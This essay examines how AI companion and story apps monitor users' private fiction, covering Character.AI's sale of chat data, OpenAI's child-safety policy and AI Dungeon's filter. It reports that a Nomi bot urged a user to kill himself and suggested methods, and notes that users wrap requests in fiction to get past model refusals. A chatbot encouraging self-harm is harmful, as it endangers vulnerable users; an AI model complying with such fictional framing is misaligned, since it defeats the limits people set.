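Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal and operational troubles (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). It planned to auction the platform, including the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each chat came with the user's profile and IP address and, for flagged users, a risk score that Character.AI had assigned.

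Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They cited the company's privacy policy, in which it told users that it did not sell personal information for money, and argued that the proposed deal would not require the buyer to follow that policy or honor users' deletion requests. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the court had already ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman at the states' urging.

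Character.AI announced the winner of its auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed less than three weeks earlier with backing from the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, bid more than $32 million. Character.AI denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It says that adults' chats will move with the platform so that these users can keep using it, and that no accounts or data belonging to under-18s will move. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

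Leaving out minors is a substantial concession, but it can protect only the minors whom Character.AI has identified. If a 15-year-old claimed to be 20 and the age check missed it, those chats would go to the buyer. The risk scores are a problem for adults too. The purpose limit in the 2013 surveillance principles would let a new owner use the scores only for safety, but the states say that nothing in the deal they saw would have imposed that limit.

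### Nomi's refusal to "censor"

Nomi is a companion app from Glimpse.AI, a company with seven staff. One user, Al Nowatzki, created a bot called Erin as a romantic partner. After some months he set up a role-play in which he, Erin and another bot were in a love triangle, and the other bot had killed Erin. Erin began writing to him from the "afterlife", then encouraged him to kill himself so that they could be together, and suggested how. Futurism recounts the case from the original report in MIT Technology Review.

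A dead lover who calls the living to follow is an old theme in fiction, and Nowatzki had written the premise himself. But a ghost in a novel speaks to another character, while this one spoke directly to Nowatzki, and its advice on how to die also applied outside the story.

Nomi answered, "we don't want to put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts", according to the reprint in ISPR's *Company creates AI chatbot that encourages suicide*. The company preferred to rely on training the model to care about the user. It later told eSafety that a properly trained model detects and responds to distress better than a separate tool for measuring users' mood. The company's position has some merit, because a crude block on the subject of suicide would cut off a grieving user who needed to talk, and anyone writing a tragedy.

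Researchers and critics thought the bot's explicit instructions and the company's response set the case apart from earlier ones. ISPR, a site about the sense of presence that media can create, added that Nomi was defending a product as if it were a sentient being. That criticism seems right, because a limit on what the bot writes restrains the company's own product. Nowatzki could still have typed whatever he liked without anyone reading it, and would have lost only one possible turn in his story. The appeal to training was also weak, because the training had just failed.

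A companion app can respond to a suicidal user without refusing to discuss suicide. 404 Media reports that Replika sends a link to a suicide prevention hotline when a user seems suicidal. This doesn't end the conversation or alert anyone else to it. Nomi did not direct users to help in this way between July and September 2025, more than four months after the story appeared. It later told eSafety that it had added a "hidden, always present" instruction for every companion to reject encouragement of self-harm, which is in effect the kind of limit the company once called censorship.

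### Who watched what

The companies' measures differed as follows.

| App and period | What the company checked | What it told users | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Sexual role-play | Nothing beforehand | Output limit, with stronger age checks |
| Character.AI, mid-2025 | Prompts and replies | A pop-up when the filter withheld a reply | Output limit, with some bans |
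| Character.AI, from November 2025 | Chats and connected accounts, to estimate age | About four weeks' public notice | Age limit |
| Nomi, mid-2025 | Prompts and replies on some of its models | A warning after some forbidden image requests | Partial output limit, with seven-day suspensions for repeated requests for child abuse material |

Human review of chats played a smaller part in these disputes than it did at AI Dungeon. Character.AI had 37 safety staff in September 2025, 16 of them moderators. In the previous three months, the company had confirmed 5,333 user reports about pornography, self-harm or child sexual exploitation. A user who reports a chat is asking someone to look at it, which justifies reading it much better than a flag the user never sees. eSafety gives no figure for how many chats the moderators opened without a user report.

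Nomi had no dedicated moderators. eSafety considers this a serious gap because people have to check automated decisions and handle appeals. The lack of moderators is partly an advantage for privacy, since nobody has the job of reading flagged chats, but Nomi did save the details of forbidden image prompts to review in later safety tests. Both Nomi and Character.AI also trained their models on users' conversations, so a role-play could be used for training even if no moderator saw it.

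Character.AI told the regulator it was developing software to detect negative emotions and intervene in a crisis. Chai, another of the four apps, deliberately avoids such software, calling it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". It instead tries to classify what the user wants from the conversation. This approach is better suited to sad stories, but it is still hard to tell what the user wants when the user is also one of the characters.

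## The case for detecting and punishing abusive fiction

OpenAI bans people who try to get ChatGPT to write sexual stories about children, even if they meant to keep the stories private. Some child-safety organisations want every AI company to look for such attempts. Thorn, which builds software for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), developed recommendations with AI companies and the organisation All Tech Is Human. *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, the two organisations' comment to the US standards agency NIST, advises companies to scan prompts and replies for CSAM and for "child sexual exploitation material" (CSEM), a wider category that includes "text promoting sexual interest in children".

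Other child-safety bodies say less about fiction. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds CSAM and gets it removed, deals with images but is also concerned about text role-play with child characters. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives companies' reports of child exploitation in the United States and passes them to police. Its president, Michelle DeLaune, welcomed built-in safeguards in a foreword to OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) but did not mention written stories.

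### The company as co-author

A company that runs a language model helps write its customers' fiction, unlike a firm that sells word processors. In AI Dungeon, the model often supplied most of the explicit detail. On this view, the company is a co-author and may decline to write a scene without proving that it would hurt anyone, just as a human ghostwriter could turn down such a commission and refuse to work with that client again.

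OpenAI's rule closely fits this argument, though OpenAI does not make the argument itself. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, names sexual content involving minors as the only content a model must never produce, "whether fictional or real". The model may write erotica about adults in some contexts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with his maths teacher. The model declines and offers a story about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences, without sexual detail. A novelist can therefore use the model to help write about abuse, but not to write the sexual scene.

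OpenAI's rule on editing is the best sign that its ban on sexual content about minors has a purpose beyond preventing harm. The model may translate, summarise or correct text that a user supplies, even if it would normally refuse to write such text, because the user already has it and gains little from a corrected copy. OpenAI makes no such exception for sexual content about minors, although the same reasoning would apply. Refusing to correct the punctuation in an existing story does little to protect anyone, but it makes sense if the company does not want to help produce such stories.

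Co-authorship justifies limiting what the model writes. Justifying a ban also requires the premise that a company may drop customers for what they ask it to write. That is plausible, but the company then needs a record of who asked. Refusal already involves some detection, since a model must recognise a request to decline it. The company intrudes further when it flags the account and has someone read the session. Co-authorship also counts against some bans. Latitude closed accounts over sentences its own game had generated, and a co-author can hardly punish the other writer for text it produced itself.

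### Whether the fiction is wrong in itself

One argument for the ban is that a story written to arouse readers with a child's abuse is wrong even if nobody ever acts on it. The reader takes pleasure in the idea of a grave wrong, and the story demeans real children, even if it names none, by presenting children as fit for sexual use. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, came close to this view when she discussed chatbots built to simulate sex with children. "There can be no justification for these sites to exist," she said (*‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website*, IWF, 2025), though the site she was discussing also displayed illegal images.

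Murder stories are the obvious difficulty for this argument, because millions of people enjoy them and few think a crime novel degrades everyone who resembles the victim. A defender of the ban can answer that crime readers mostly enjoy the suspense or the puzzle, whereas people aroused by abusive fiction are responding to the abuse itself. This is partly true, but some horror fans do enjoy the cruelty, and people can be aroused by fantasies they would never want to carry out. The answer also doesn't cover writers who have another purpose, such as the AI Dungeon player who used the game to deal with childhood sexual abuse.

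The main reply comes from the philosophers Moen and Sterri, who discussed child sex robots, fictional depictions of abuse and computer-generated imagery in 2018. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) summarises their argument that making and using such material may not be inherently harmful if no real child is involved, and that it might sometimes prevent offences by giving people another outlet.

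Ó Ciardha and colleagues, one of whom works at Thorn but wrote in a personal capacity, think newer technology has made this reply outdated. An important dataset for training image models contained links to CSAM. People use image tools to make sexual pictures of identifiable children, and teenagers make them of classmates. The tools can also produce scenes more violent than the material they were trained on. These are strong objections to generated images, which are the paper's subject. The first two mostly don't apply to text, because a story about an invented child uses no photograph and depicts no identifiable child. The third does apply, since a model without limits can write any cruelty a user describes.

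In the same paper, Ó Ciardha and colleagues concede that some carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM, might help certain people live without offending. Under their conditions, it must not depict real children or be built from representations of them, and they would want strict evidence before anyone relied on it. They do not propose written fiction, but it could meet the condition about real children more easily than a photorealistic image could.

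The claim that fiction degrades real children is much stronger when the child in the story exists. A neighbour's daughter who is named in a sexual story could suffer badly if the text got out. NCMEC already recognises that words can harm a child. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it notifies platforms about "predatory text", meaning sexually predatory comments or personal information about an identified child victim. That category covers material NCMEC finds on platforms, not private stories, but a provider could reasonably treat a story about a real, named child differently from one about an invented child.

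When the children in a story are wholly invented, the argument for detecting and punishing it rests on a moral conviction. A company may act on that conviction when it decides what its model will write. But the conviction is a weak reason to read someone's private manuscript, because the search would be for a bad attitude rather than a way to protect a particular child.

### Whether it encourages offending

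Another argument is that the fiction may make real abuse more likely. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two ways generated abuse material could do this. Some people seek ever more novel or taboo pornography, and synthetic material may lead them from legal to illegal content. Others have a sexual interest in children but have held back out of conscience or fear of the law. They may start with synthetic material because it seems safe, tell themselves that nobody is hurt, and find the next step easier to excuse. Online groups that approve of the material can reinforce both patterns.

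Role-play might pose more of a risk than a story, because the user takes part. The IWF found chatbots on one website that offered scenarios such as "child and teacher alone after class". In its report on AI-generated abuse material, the IWF (2026) fears that such chatbots normalise abuse and give offenders "an outlet" for their sexual thoughts about children. Moen and Sterri thought an outlet might be beneficial. The two sides disagree about whether acting out a desire with a machine satisfies or strengthens it. Most of the research that child-safety bodies cite concerns people who view CSAM, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to people who write fiction.

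The argument for punishing users as well as blocking the text is that penalties deter people. Ó Ciardha and colleagues draw on Lawless Space Theory, which holds that people are more likely to behave in sexually harmful ways online where they think they are unlikely to be held to account. The IWF has some evidence for this. Its analysts saw that users of dark web forums were largely unwilling to make CSAM with Grok, a commercial AI tool, because they thought using a major platform carried a significant risk of being identified and arrested.

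This is better evidence for punishment than anything in the theory, because the people deterred are the ones the rules are meant for. But they feared arrest over images, which is a much greater threat than a ban over a written story. They also had an alternative, since anyone with some technical skill can run an open model on their own computer without a provider monitoring it. Monitoring may therefore keep such users off the large services without much reducing what they produce.

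### Fiction alongside real abuse

Fiction sometimes comes with evidence of a crime against a real child, who is a victim even if the rest of the story is invented. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload CSAM as part of a story while trying to draw the model into sexual role-play, and that others upload it and ask for a detailed description. The IWF has also found chatbot pages that displayed images of confirmed victims.

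This is the strongest of the three grounds, but it mainly supports checking files. OpenAI uses hash-matching to find known images and a Thorn classifier to find new ones, and neither requires interpreting a story. A matching upload is a good reason to read the conversation around it, since a child may be in danger now. Text-only sessions have no file to match, so this reason for reading them doesn't apply.

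Child-safety groups argue that sexualised fiction about minors and CSAM are connected. Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) says that sexualised content about wholly fictional minors turns up in the same places as CSAM. This is evidence about people who collect CSAM, but it does not show how many people who write dark fiction with a chatbot also possess it. OpenAI has given no figure for how many role-plays included an upload.

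Text alone can reveal abuse. A supposed role-play may describe what the user is really doing to a child, and details such as a real name, an address or a plan to meet would justify a closer look. More generally, people use fictional framing to get help that a model would otherwise refuse, so a provider cannot assume a request is harmless just because the user calls it a story.

### What OpenAI bans and what it reports

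OpenAI's policy, published on 29 September 2025, prohibits "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" along with CSAM, grooming and other ways of exploiting minors. It sets out different consequences for different conduct.

| What the user does | What OpenAI says it does |
|---|---|
| Tries to get a fictional story that puts minors in sexually inappropriate or abusive situations | Bans the account |
| Uploads apparent CSAM within a fictional role-play | Bans the account and reports it to NCMEC |
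| Tries to generate or upload CSAM or CSEM | Bans the user and reports them to NCMEC |

On the most natural reading, the writer of a text-only story loses their account but is not reported. In the passage about stories and role-play, OpenAI says it reports accounts "when apparent CSAM is involved". The last row makes this less certain, because OpenAI does not define CSEM in the policy. Thorn's definition covers text that promotes sexual interest in children, which Thorn explains as content meant to reduce the stigma around abuse. Most fiction has no such aim, but a reviewer might think a story presenting abuse as harmless does. OpenAI could clarify this by saying whether CSEM includes invented stories.

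The wording on bans is also broad enough to cover a novel about a child with a violent father or a survivor's fictionalised account of their own childhood, since both put a minor in an abusive situation. OpenAI surely does not mean to ban all such writers, since the *Model Spec* allows non-graphic depictions of abuse in educational contexts and accounts of personal harm. But a user who has read only the child-safety policy could not be sure of that, so the policy falls short of the Santa Clara standard of advance notice.

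OpenAI says that its staff review content only after a classifier flags possible abuse, and that only trained experts on the responsible teams can see it. This is an improvement on the arrangements behind the Taskup leak of 2021. The policy also applies to apps built on OpenAI's models. When a user of one of these apps tries to generate CSAM or CSEM, OpenAI tells the developer and gives them a chance to ban the user. If the developer fails to fix a persistent problem, OpenAI bans the developer. The developer of a small story app therefore has a strong reason to act on any notice, even one they think is mistaken.

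In its 2026 proposals, OpenAI recommends that companies also look for "repeated probing or iterative refinement intended to bypass safeguards". A novelist who rewords a refused scene five times could look much the same. OpenAI wants human review before any report, with enough of the chat to establish what it means and no unnecessary personal data. That should catch many cases where a novelist has been flagged by mistake.

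### What the reporting figures count

OpenAI made 75,027 reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline in the first half of 2025, covering 74,559 pieces of content. In the first half of 2026 it made 126,597 reports, about 69% more, covering 126,226 pieces, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

These totals do not show how many people write abusive fiction with ChatGPT. OpenAI files a report when it identifies CSAM or child endangerment, so a user it bans for a text-only story should not normally appear in the count. It may file several reports about one person or one image, and it counts the supplementary reports it sends on the most serious cases, such as ongoing sexual abuse. The totals do not separate uploads from typed requests, or role-play from anything else. More users, better detection or more abuse could each explain the increase. OpenAI publishes no separate figure for bans over fiction,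 which would show how often it enforces the rule.

NCMEC's figures do not show how many reports involve written fiction. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down more than 1.5 million reports from 2025 that involved generative AI. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of them, none with information police could act on. The rest included over 145,000 about people using AI to alter CSAM files, more than 30,000 about attempts to generate CSAM from uploaded images and text prompts, and over 7,000 about people who made or possessed AI-generated CSAM. Another 3,000 concerned other exploitation, such as grooming through chat. In more than 133,000 cases, NCMEC could not tell how anyone had used the technology. The breakdown has no category for written fiction, though these groups may include a few stories.

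### The objection that private text has no victim

The objection that there is no victim is largely right for a story about an invented child that an adult writes and shows to nobody. IWF chief executive Smith has said that AI-generated CSAM "is not a victimless crime", but she was speaking of images. One of her reasons was that some image models were trained on pictures of real abuse, which is not true of a written story in the same way. Her other reason was that viewing CSAM can normalise abuse, and the two sides dispute whether fiction has that effect.

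The co-author argument is a better defense of OpenAI's policy because it does not depend on there being a victim. But a ban from ChatGPT harms the user more than a ghostwriter's refusal would, because the user loses a tool they may also use for work or study and may be unable to open a new account. Reporting someone to NCMEC is even more serious because it can lead to a police investigation. OpenAI's distinction between stories that it punishes with a ban and apparent CSAM that it reports is therefore sensible, as long as the company keeps to it.

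Much of the remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Ó Ciardha and colleagues consider it an extraordinary claim that AI-generated CSAM is harmless, and want extraordinary evidence for it. The 2013 surveillance principles put the burden on whoever does the monitoring. Both positions can be right if they are applied to different acts. A company that declines to write a scene withholds only its own work and need not prove that the scene is dangerous. But a company that has staff read a private story or closes the writer's account is doing something to another person, and should be able to show that blocking the text was not enough.

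## The case for leaving private fiction unread

People who want private fiction left unread argue that writers leave scenes out when they know somebody may read their drafts. On this view, the damage starts with that self-censorship, long before any ban or police report. They can argue this while accepting that some private fiction may be harmful.

### A draft as a form of thinking

The American law professor Neil Richards calls the interest at stake intellectual privacy. In *The Dangers of Surveillance*, Richards (2013) rests it on two claims. The first is a value judgment that free people should be able to make up their own minds about ideas "political and trivial", and that for this they need room to think, read and talk to people they trust. The second is a factual claim that people who know they are being watched while they do these things drift towards "the mainstream and the boring".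 Someone who accepted the first claim but doubted the second could think that watching does rather little harm.

Richards writes mainly about governments but extends the argument to companies, partly because governments can buy or subpoena what companies collect. The newspaper's demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations and the auction of Character.AI's chats show that other private parties can also obtain such records.

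Fiction fits the theory well. A novelist may try out a murderer's voice, find it unconvincing and delete it. The deleted page is poor evidence of what the novelist believes, and the novelist has not decided to share it, as they would by publishing it. A writer who worked on paper could burn the page, but current technology creates records and preserves drafts by design, as Richards observes in remarks reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Always Watched*. Kaminski (2015) similarly argues that search engines and e-books have removed many of the customs and practical obstacles that used to keep reading private.

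The theory applies less clearly to pornography. Richards limits it to "intellectual" activities, which he defines broadly, but someone who writes a sex scene for arousal may not be working out any idea. A defender can answer that sexual fantasy is one way people discover what they want. In practice, a provider that protected only serious fiction would also have to read each story to find out whether it was serious, and the writer objects to having the story read.

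### When the model writes half the text

The provider's best reply to Richards is that an AI model, unlike a diary, writes back. This makes the company a co-author of the story rather than a bystander, and a writer can't expect to keep a manuscript secret from a co-author.

Cohen (1996), in *A Right to Read Anonymously*, argued that reading deserves the same protection as speech because what people say grows out of what they have read and heard. At the time, publishers were planning software that could record which essay in a collection a customer opened and charge for each use. Cohen also noticed that electronic text was blurring the line between reading and speech, since a reader who chooses a path through linked pages helps to construct the text. Interactive fiction blurs it much further, because an AI Dungeon player writes one paragraph and reads the next. Cohen's argument covers both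 the writing and the reading.

Even if the company is a party to the conversation, no employee has to see the player's text for the model to answer it. A secretary who types a novel from dictation takes part in making it, but the novelist would still have good reason to complain if the secretary passed the pages round the office.

Co-writing weakens the privacy claim in one respect, because a scene written mostly by the model reveals less of the user's mind than a diary entry would. But for the same reason, such a scene is also weaker evidence against the user.

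Richards quotes a different objection from the American judge Richard Posner, who held that machine sifting cannot invade privacy because a computer is not sentient. Posner added that the sifting keeps people from reading most private data. His argument seems right about a classifier that blocks a sentence without alerting anyone, but less convincing about one that sends the session to a reviewer, because the writer then has to think about the reviewer too. Posner also assumes that officers would read more if the machine did not sort the data first, but a provider could choose to have nobody read private fiction at all.

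### Whether people who feel watched write and read less

The best-known evidence for Richards's factual claim comes from a survey taken after Edward Snowden began leaking documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in June 2013. The writers' organisation PEN American Center surveyed its members that October, in 528 online interviews over twelve days, according to *Chills* (2014) on the law blog barnoldlaw. PEN America's *Chilling Effects* (2013) reports that 16% had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic, and another 11% had seriously considered it. It also reports that 16% had avoided web searches or sites that might look suspicious, and 24% had avoided certain subjects by phone or email.

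The writers' comments bear more directly on fiction. One had dropped an idea for a book on civil defence in the Cold War because they worried about how searches for "nuclear blast" and "bomb shelters" would look. Another, working on a book with a lot of difficult material, had hesitated to research anything related to child abuse, and even to mention this in the survey.

The survey relied on writers' own reports of what they did, and PEN America was campaigning against the surveillance it asked about. Its members were also more likely than the general public to disapprove of the government's data collection (66% compared with 44%). PEN America had no earlier survey to compare with. One political cartoonist recalled being inspired by the belief that the Nixon administration was watching. About three in four respondents reported neither avoiding a topic nor seriously considering it, so the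 survey suggests that surveillance leads a minority of writers to avoid some subjects.

In a wider survey, PEN (2015) later concluded that writers in liberal democracies were censoring themselves at levels approaching those in undemocratic countries. But the 772 respondents, from 50 countries, were self-selected, as The Intercept (2015) points out, and worried writers were probably more likely to respond.

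People's behavior is better evidence than their self-reports, and Penney measured it in *Chilling Effects* using Wikipedia's traffic records. Penney selected 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a US Department of Homeland Security list for monitoring social media. The articles received more than 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014, and Penney compared the level and trend of monthly views before and after June 2013. Penney also had 415 internet users rate the topics to find out which were most likely to raise privacy concerns.

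Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, puts the fall in traffic at nearly 30%. The drop was larger for topics that people considered especially sensitive. A general loss of interest in terrorism would not obviously explain that larger drop, but it could explain part of the overall fall, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised traffic just before the leaks. Penney also chose articles that nervous readers might avoid, so the 30% does not apply to Wikipedia as a whole.

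Both studies concern a government that can arrest people, and neither involves anyone writing a story with a model. The worst a provider can usually do is close an account, which should frighten people less. But few PEN members probably had any sign that the NSA had noticed them, whereas AI Dungeon players saw the filter act in the middle of a scene. Vice reported that AetherDevSecOps, the researcher who examined the game's adventures, thought players now had to make "a mental check" of each input. It seems safe to assume that some users of a monitored model write more cautiously, but any estimate of how many would be a guess.

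People don't change their behaviour because of monitoring they don't know about, but Richards gives two reasons against keeping it secret. Secret programmes tend to come out, and even while they stay secret they give the watcher power to embarrass people or enforce rules selectively. Secrecy would also fail the Santa Clara test of notice. A provider that has staff read private fiction must therefore either deceive its users or inhibit some of them, and it can avoid that choice only by reading less.

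### What writers say about filters and refusals

Professional writers have commented more on models refusing requests than on moderators reading their work. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Love and colleagues (2024) held three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and then discussed the experience. They rated the tools' support for creativity at 54.6 on average, on a scale where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

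Many of the comedians described the filters as censorship. One explained that comedians normally write something offensive, see what is wrong with it and fix it, but the model started fixing the material "before you have a chance to explore". Another asked for dark material, but the model apparently treated the request as a sign of suicide risk and stopped answering. A third asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion, although the model readily wrote a monologue by a white man.

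The study is mostly of historical interest, because those models are now outdated. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, expected complaints about censorship before they began, and they recruited comedians who already used AI, partly from their own network. Still, the comedians' account of how a joke develops matches Richards's idea that people need to try out bad versions. However, the comedians faced limits on what the models would write, and nobody had threatened to read their drafts. They lost the help of a tool but could still write the joke themselves.

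Some refusals may be useful. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Zhu and Fan (2026) asked 22 creative writers to each bring three requests from their unfinished work, one for planning, one for drafting and one for revising. The researchers had instructed a chatbot to refuse every request. Each writer read at least 18 refusals in various tones, from humorous to scolding. Every refusal explained why the writer shouldn't ask a machine for this and what a machine cannot do, and suggested three other activities, such as visiting a café to gather details for a setting.

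After a refusal, one writer who had planned to touch up the model's output decided instead to look for real experiences that would make the story more realistic. Another, who had wanted new ideas from the model, went back to the ones already on the page. But some writers who already knew what they wanted found a refusal merely a nuisance, and one warned that people might give up if it came at the very beginning. The writers generally wanted a refusal to include both a reason and an alternative. In 2021, AI Dungeon showed players a message that the AI didn't know what to say, which gave neither a reason nor an alternative.

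Using this study to defend content filters would be a mistake. The requests were innocuous, such as linking two paragraphs into a plot, and the refusals were about relying too much on AI. A writer who finds "try this yourself" helpful may feel quite differently about being told that a scene is unacceptable. The participants also knew that refusals were coming and were reacting to samples, so the study doesn't show whether anyone's writing improved.

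### Survivors and people who rehearse their fears

The privacy argument matters most to people who use fiction to deal with something they cannot easily discuss. The AI Dungeon player who compared the filter to a hidden camera was a survivor of childhood sexual abuse who posted as CabbieCat. CabbieCat told Vice that a player can enter a scene, pause it or edit it at will "for the safety and comfort of the player". This gives survivors control over the story that they did not have over the abuse.

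Another player used the game to explore sadomasochistic fantasies that his wife did not share. He had started with Replika, where he could be rude or threatening without embarrassment, and saw both apps as a way to deal with his frustration without being unfaithful.

Two players' accounts cannot establish that this kind of play works as therapy, and neither player described a therapist being involved. Replaying abuse might make some people feel worse. But the accounts explain why having a human read these sessions would be especially harmful. The scene is safe partly because the survivor controls who learns of the abuse. A moderator who opens the session takes that control away, even if the moderator is kind and dismisses the flag. CabbieCat did not feel that Latitude had made the changes to protect victims like them.

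Privacy alone would not be enough for such users. A survivor who wants to re-enact what happened may need the model to write a scene that OpenAI and Latitude forbid, and an output limit would block it even if nobody read the session. Leaving the session unread does guarantee that the attempt has no further consequences.

A campaign against abusers can easily affect survivors too, as happened on the blogging site LiveJournal in 2007. At the end of May, after a group called Warriors for Innocence accused the site of sheltering paedophiles, LiveJournal suspended about 500 journals and communities. It relied heavily on the interests users had listed in their profiles, where a survivor and an abuser might both list "incest". The suspended accounts included support groups for survivors, fan fiction communities and a Spanish-language discussion of Nabokov's *Lolita*. LiveJournal's chief executive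 apologised within days, and the company restored most of the accounts.

Most of this material was visible to other people, but a provider reading private stories could just as easily repeat LiveJournal's mistake of treating what people wrote about as evidence of why they wrote it. The mistake would also be harder to correct. LiveJournal reversed its decision because thousands of users saw familiar journals disappear and protested together. When a provider closes an account over an unpublished story, nobody else knows what the story contained, and a survivor who appeals may have to explain the abuse to a stranger.

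### Users who accepted the terms

Providers can answer that users agreed to the monitoring. It is disclosed in the terms of service, which adults are free to refuse, and other services exist. Many AI Dungeon players turned to NovelAI in 2021.

Cohen anticipated this defence. Most people usually read ordinary things for ordinary reasons, so they lose little by giving up their anonymity and accept the terms. The minority who badly need privacy are then too few to change what companies offer. They also cannot easily negotiate individually, since asking for a special exemption for embarrassing material reveals that they have some. And as monitoring spreads through an industry, people who refuse it have to give up more and more services.

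The market has turned out somewhat better than Cohen feared, as NovelAI shows. A writer with a suitable computer can also run an open model at home. But these alternatives mainly help people who know how the large services work, and many users of a general chatbot began with homework or recipes and only later tried a story. A user's agreement to the terms justifies more when the company says plainly, before the user starts to write, that staff may read flagged fiction, but it justifies very little when the company announces the reading after players have filled their accounts with private stories, as Latitude did.

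Cohen's other reply is that the intrusion was usually unnecessary, because a publisher could collect its fee and delete the customer's identity once the payment arrived. A fiction service can likewise bill its subscribers without keeping readable copies of their stories, so a company that includes a monitoring clause does so by choice and not because the product requires it.

### What unread sessions would hide

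Some users will abuse any privacy they get. A person who is molesting a child may describe it as role-play, and if no software examines the session and nobody reads it, the provider will never know. Defenders of privacy cannot answer this objection by pointing out that most users are innocent, because that does nothing to help the child.

Richards would let a government do what he calls "the digital equivalent of reading our diaries" only if it had a warrant based on probable cause. The law has its own reasons for protecting what people keep at home, but his point also applies to a provider, which should have grounds to suspect a particular person before it reads what that person wrote. Routine scanning reverses this order by examining everyone to find someone to suspect.

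Suspicion can sometimes come from outside the story, through a report from a victim or relative, or through an uploaded file that matches a known abuse image. But a text-only role-play by an abuser whom nobody has reported would produce none of these signs.

Privacy advocates reply that a scanning system rarely keeps to its first target. When Apple announced in 2021 that it would check photographs on users' phones for known CSAM before they reached its cloud storage, the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that even a narrow, carefully designed system was a back door, because Apple, or a government that put pressure on it, would only have to change what the software looked for. Apple dropped the plan the following year. The objection is stronger against classifiers that judge stories, because Apple's system would have compared files with a fixed list, while what counts as "abusive fiction"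 depends on how a company words its policy. OpenAI's 2021 ban widened to cover all erotica, although the company has since relaxed it.

A monitor's scope might expand, which is a reason to distrust it, but that does not help the child whose abuser goes unnoticed today. Someone who wants private fiction left unread has to accept that a few such cases will stay hidden. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of them monitoring would uncover, and on how many survivors' and novelists' sessions strangers would read in the process.

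## The case for limiting the model and leaving the user alone

A provider can stop its model from writing a scene without finding out who asked for it. People who favour this approach agree with child-safety organisations that a model should never produce certain kinds of text, and agree with privacy advocates that nobody should read a private draft or punish anyone for writing one. They would restrict only the model, which belongs to the provider.

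Latitude adopted this position after AI Dungeon's players protested against its 2021 filter, and calls it the Walls Approach. The walls are limits on what the model will write, and players can hit them as often as they like without any consequence for their accounts.

### How the Walls Approach works

In private play on AI Dungeon, the model is limited by a filter that picks a passing reply from several candidates, or shows the player a message if none passes. Latitude's *What triggers the AI filter?* lists one intended trigger, content "suggesting, promoting, or glorifying" the sexual exploitation of children. On AI Dungeon's moderation page, Latitude promises that humans never review the cases in which the filter acts.

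Players can add limits of their own. The Safe setting keeps out sexual, hateful and violent text, Moderate reduces it, and Mature leaves it in for players who confirm that they are adults. To apply these settings, Latitude sends the model's output to an outside company, Hive, whose software returns a safety score. Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* says that Hive deletes the text immediately and that nobody there looks at it. Even this mild control therefore involves scanning private stories and sharing parts of them with another company. Players may reasonably worry about that after the Taskup leak, although Hive's software can score a scene without a person reading it.

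Published stories get ordinary moderation. Latitude's *Community Guidelines* require creators to give their work an age rating and prohibit them from publishing hate speech or material that glorifies real tragedies, among other things. An AI tool checks the rating of each scenario, which is a starting situation that others can play, and a creator who disagrees can request a human review. The guidelines exempt private stories and unlisted stories made for personal use, even though anyone with the link can open an unlisted story.

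### The button after a block

The promise that humans never review blocked scenes may be too strong. When the filter stops a story, a pop-up includes a button for players who think the filter made a mistake. According to Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?*, pressing the button lets the player continue and sends the story "anonymously" for review so that Latitude can improve the filter. Latitude does not specify whether a person or a program reviews the story, but if a person does, humans see some of the blocked scenes.

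Staff also read players' text when players allow it for technical support or send feedback. In all three cases the player does something first, which makes the reading much easier to defend than the searches of 2021. Consent is weakest with the button, because a player in the middle of a scene presses it mainly to get on with the story. Removing the username also leaves any real names in the text. A second button that let the player continue without sending anything would solve both problems.

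Latitude admits that the filter is not always accurate. But a mistake now means the player has to make an extra click or rewrite a sentence, whereas in 2021 the player could lose their account. The best argument for the Walls Approach is that a classifier too unreliable to justify banning a user or having a stranger read the manuscript may still be reliable enough to justify withholding one paragraph.

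### Watching only the model's replies

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that scores only what the model writes. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, were concerned with psychological harm, such as emotional dependence, which may build up over months and depends on circumstances the company cannot see. They therefore looked for eight kinds of risky reply instead of trying to detect harmed users. In four, the model claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life story. In the others, it pleads with the user to stay for its own sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises always to agree with the user, or helps the user invade somebody's privacy.

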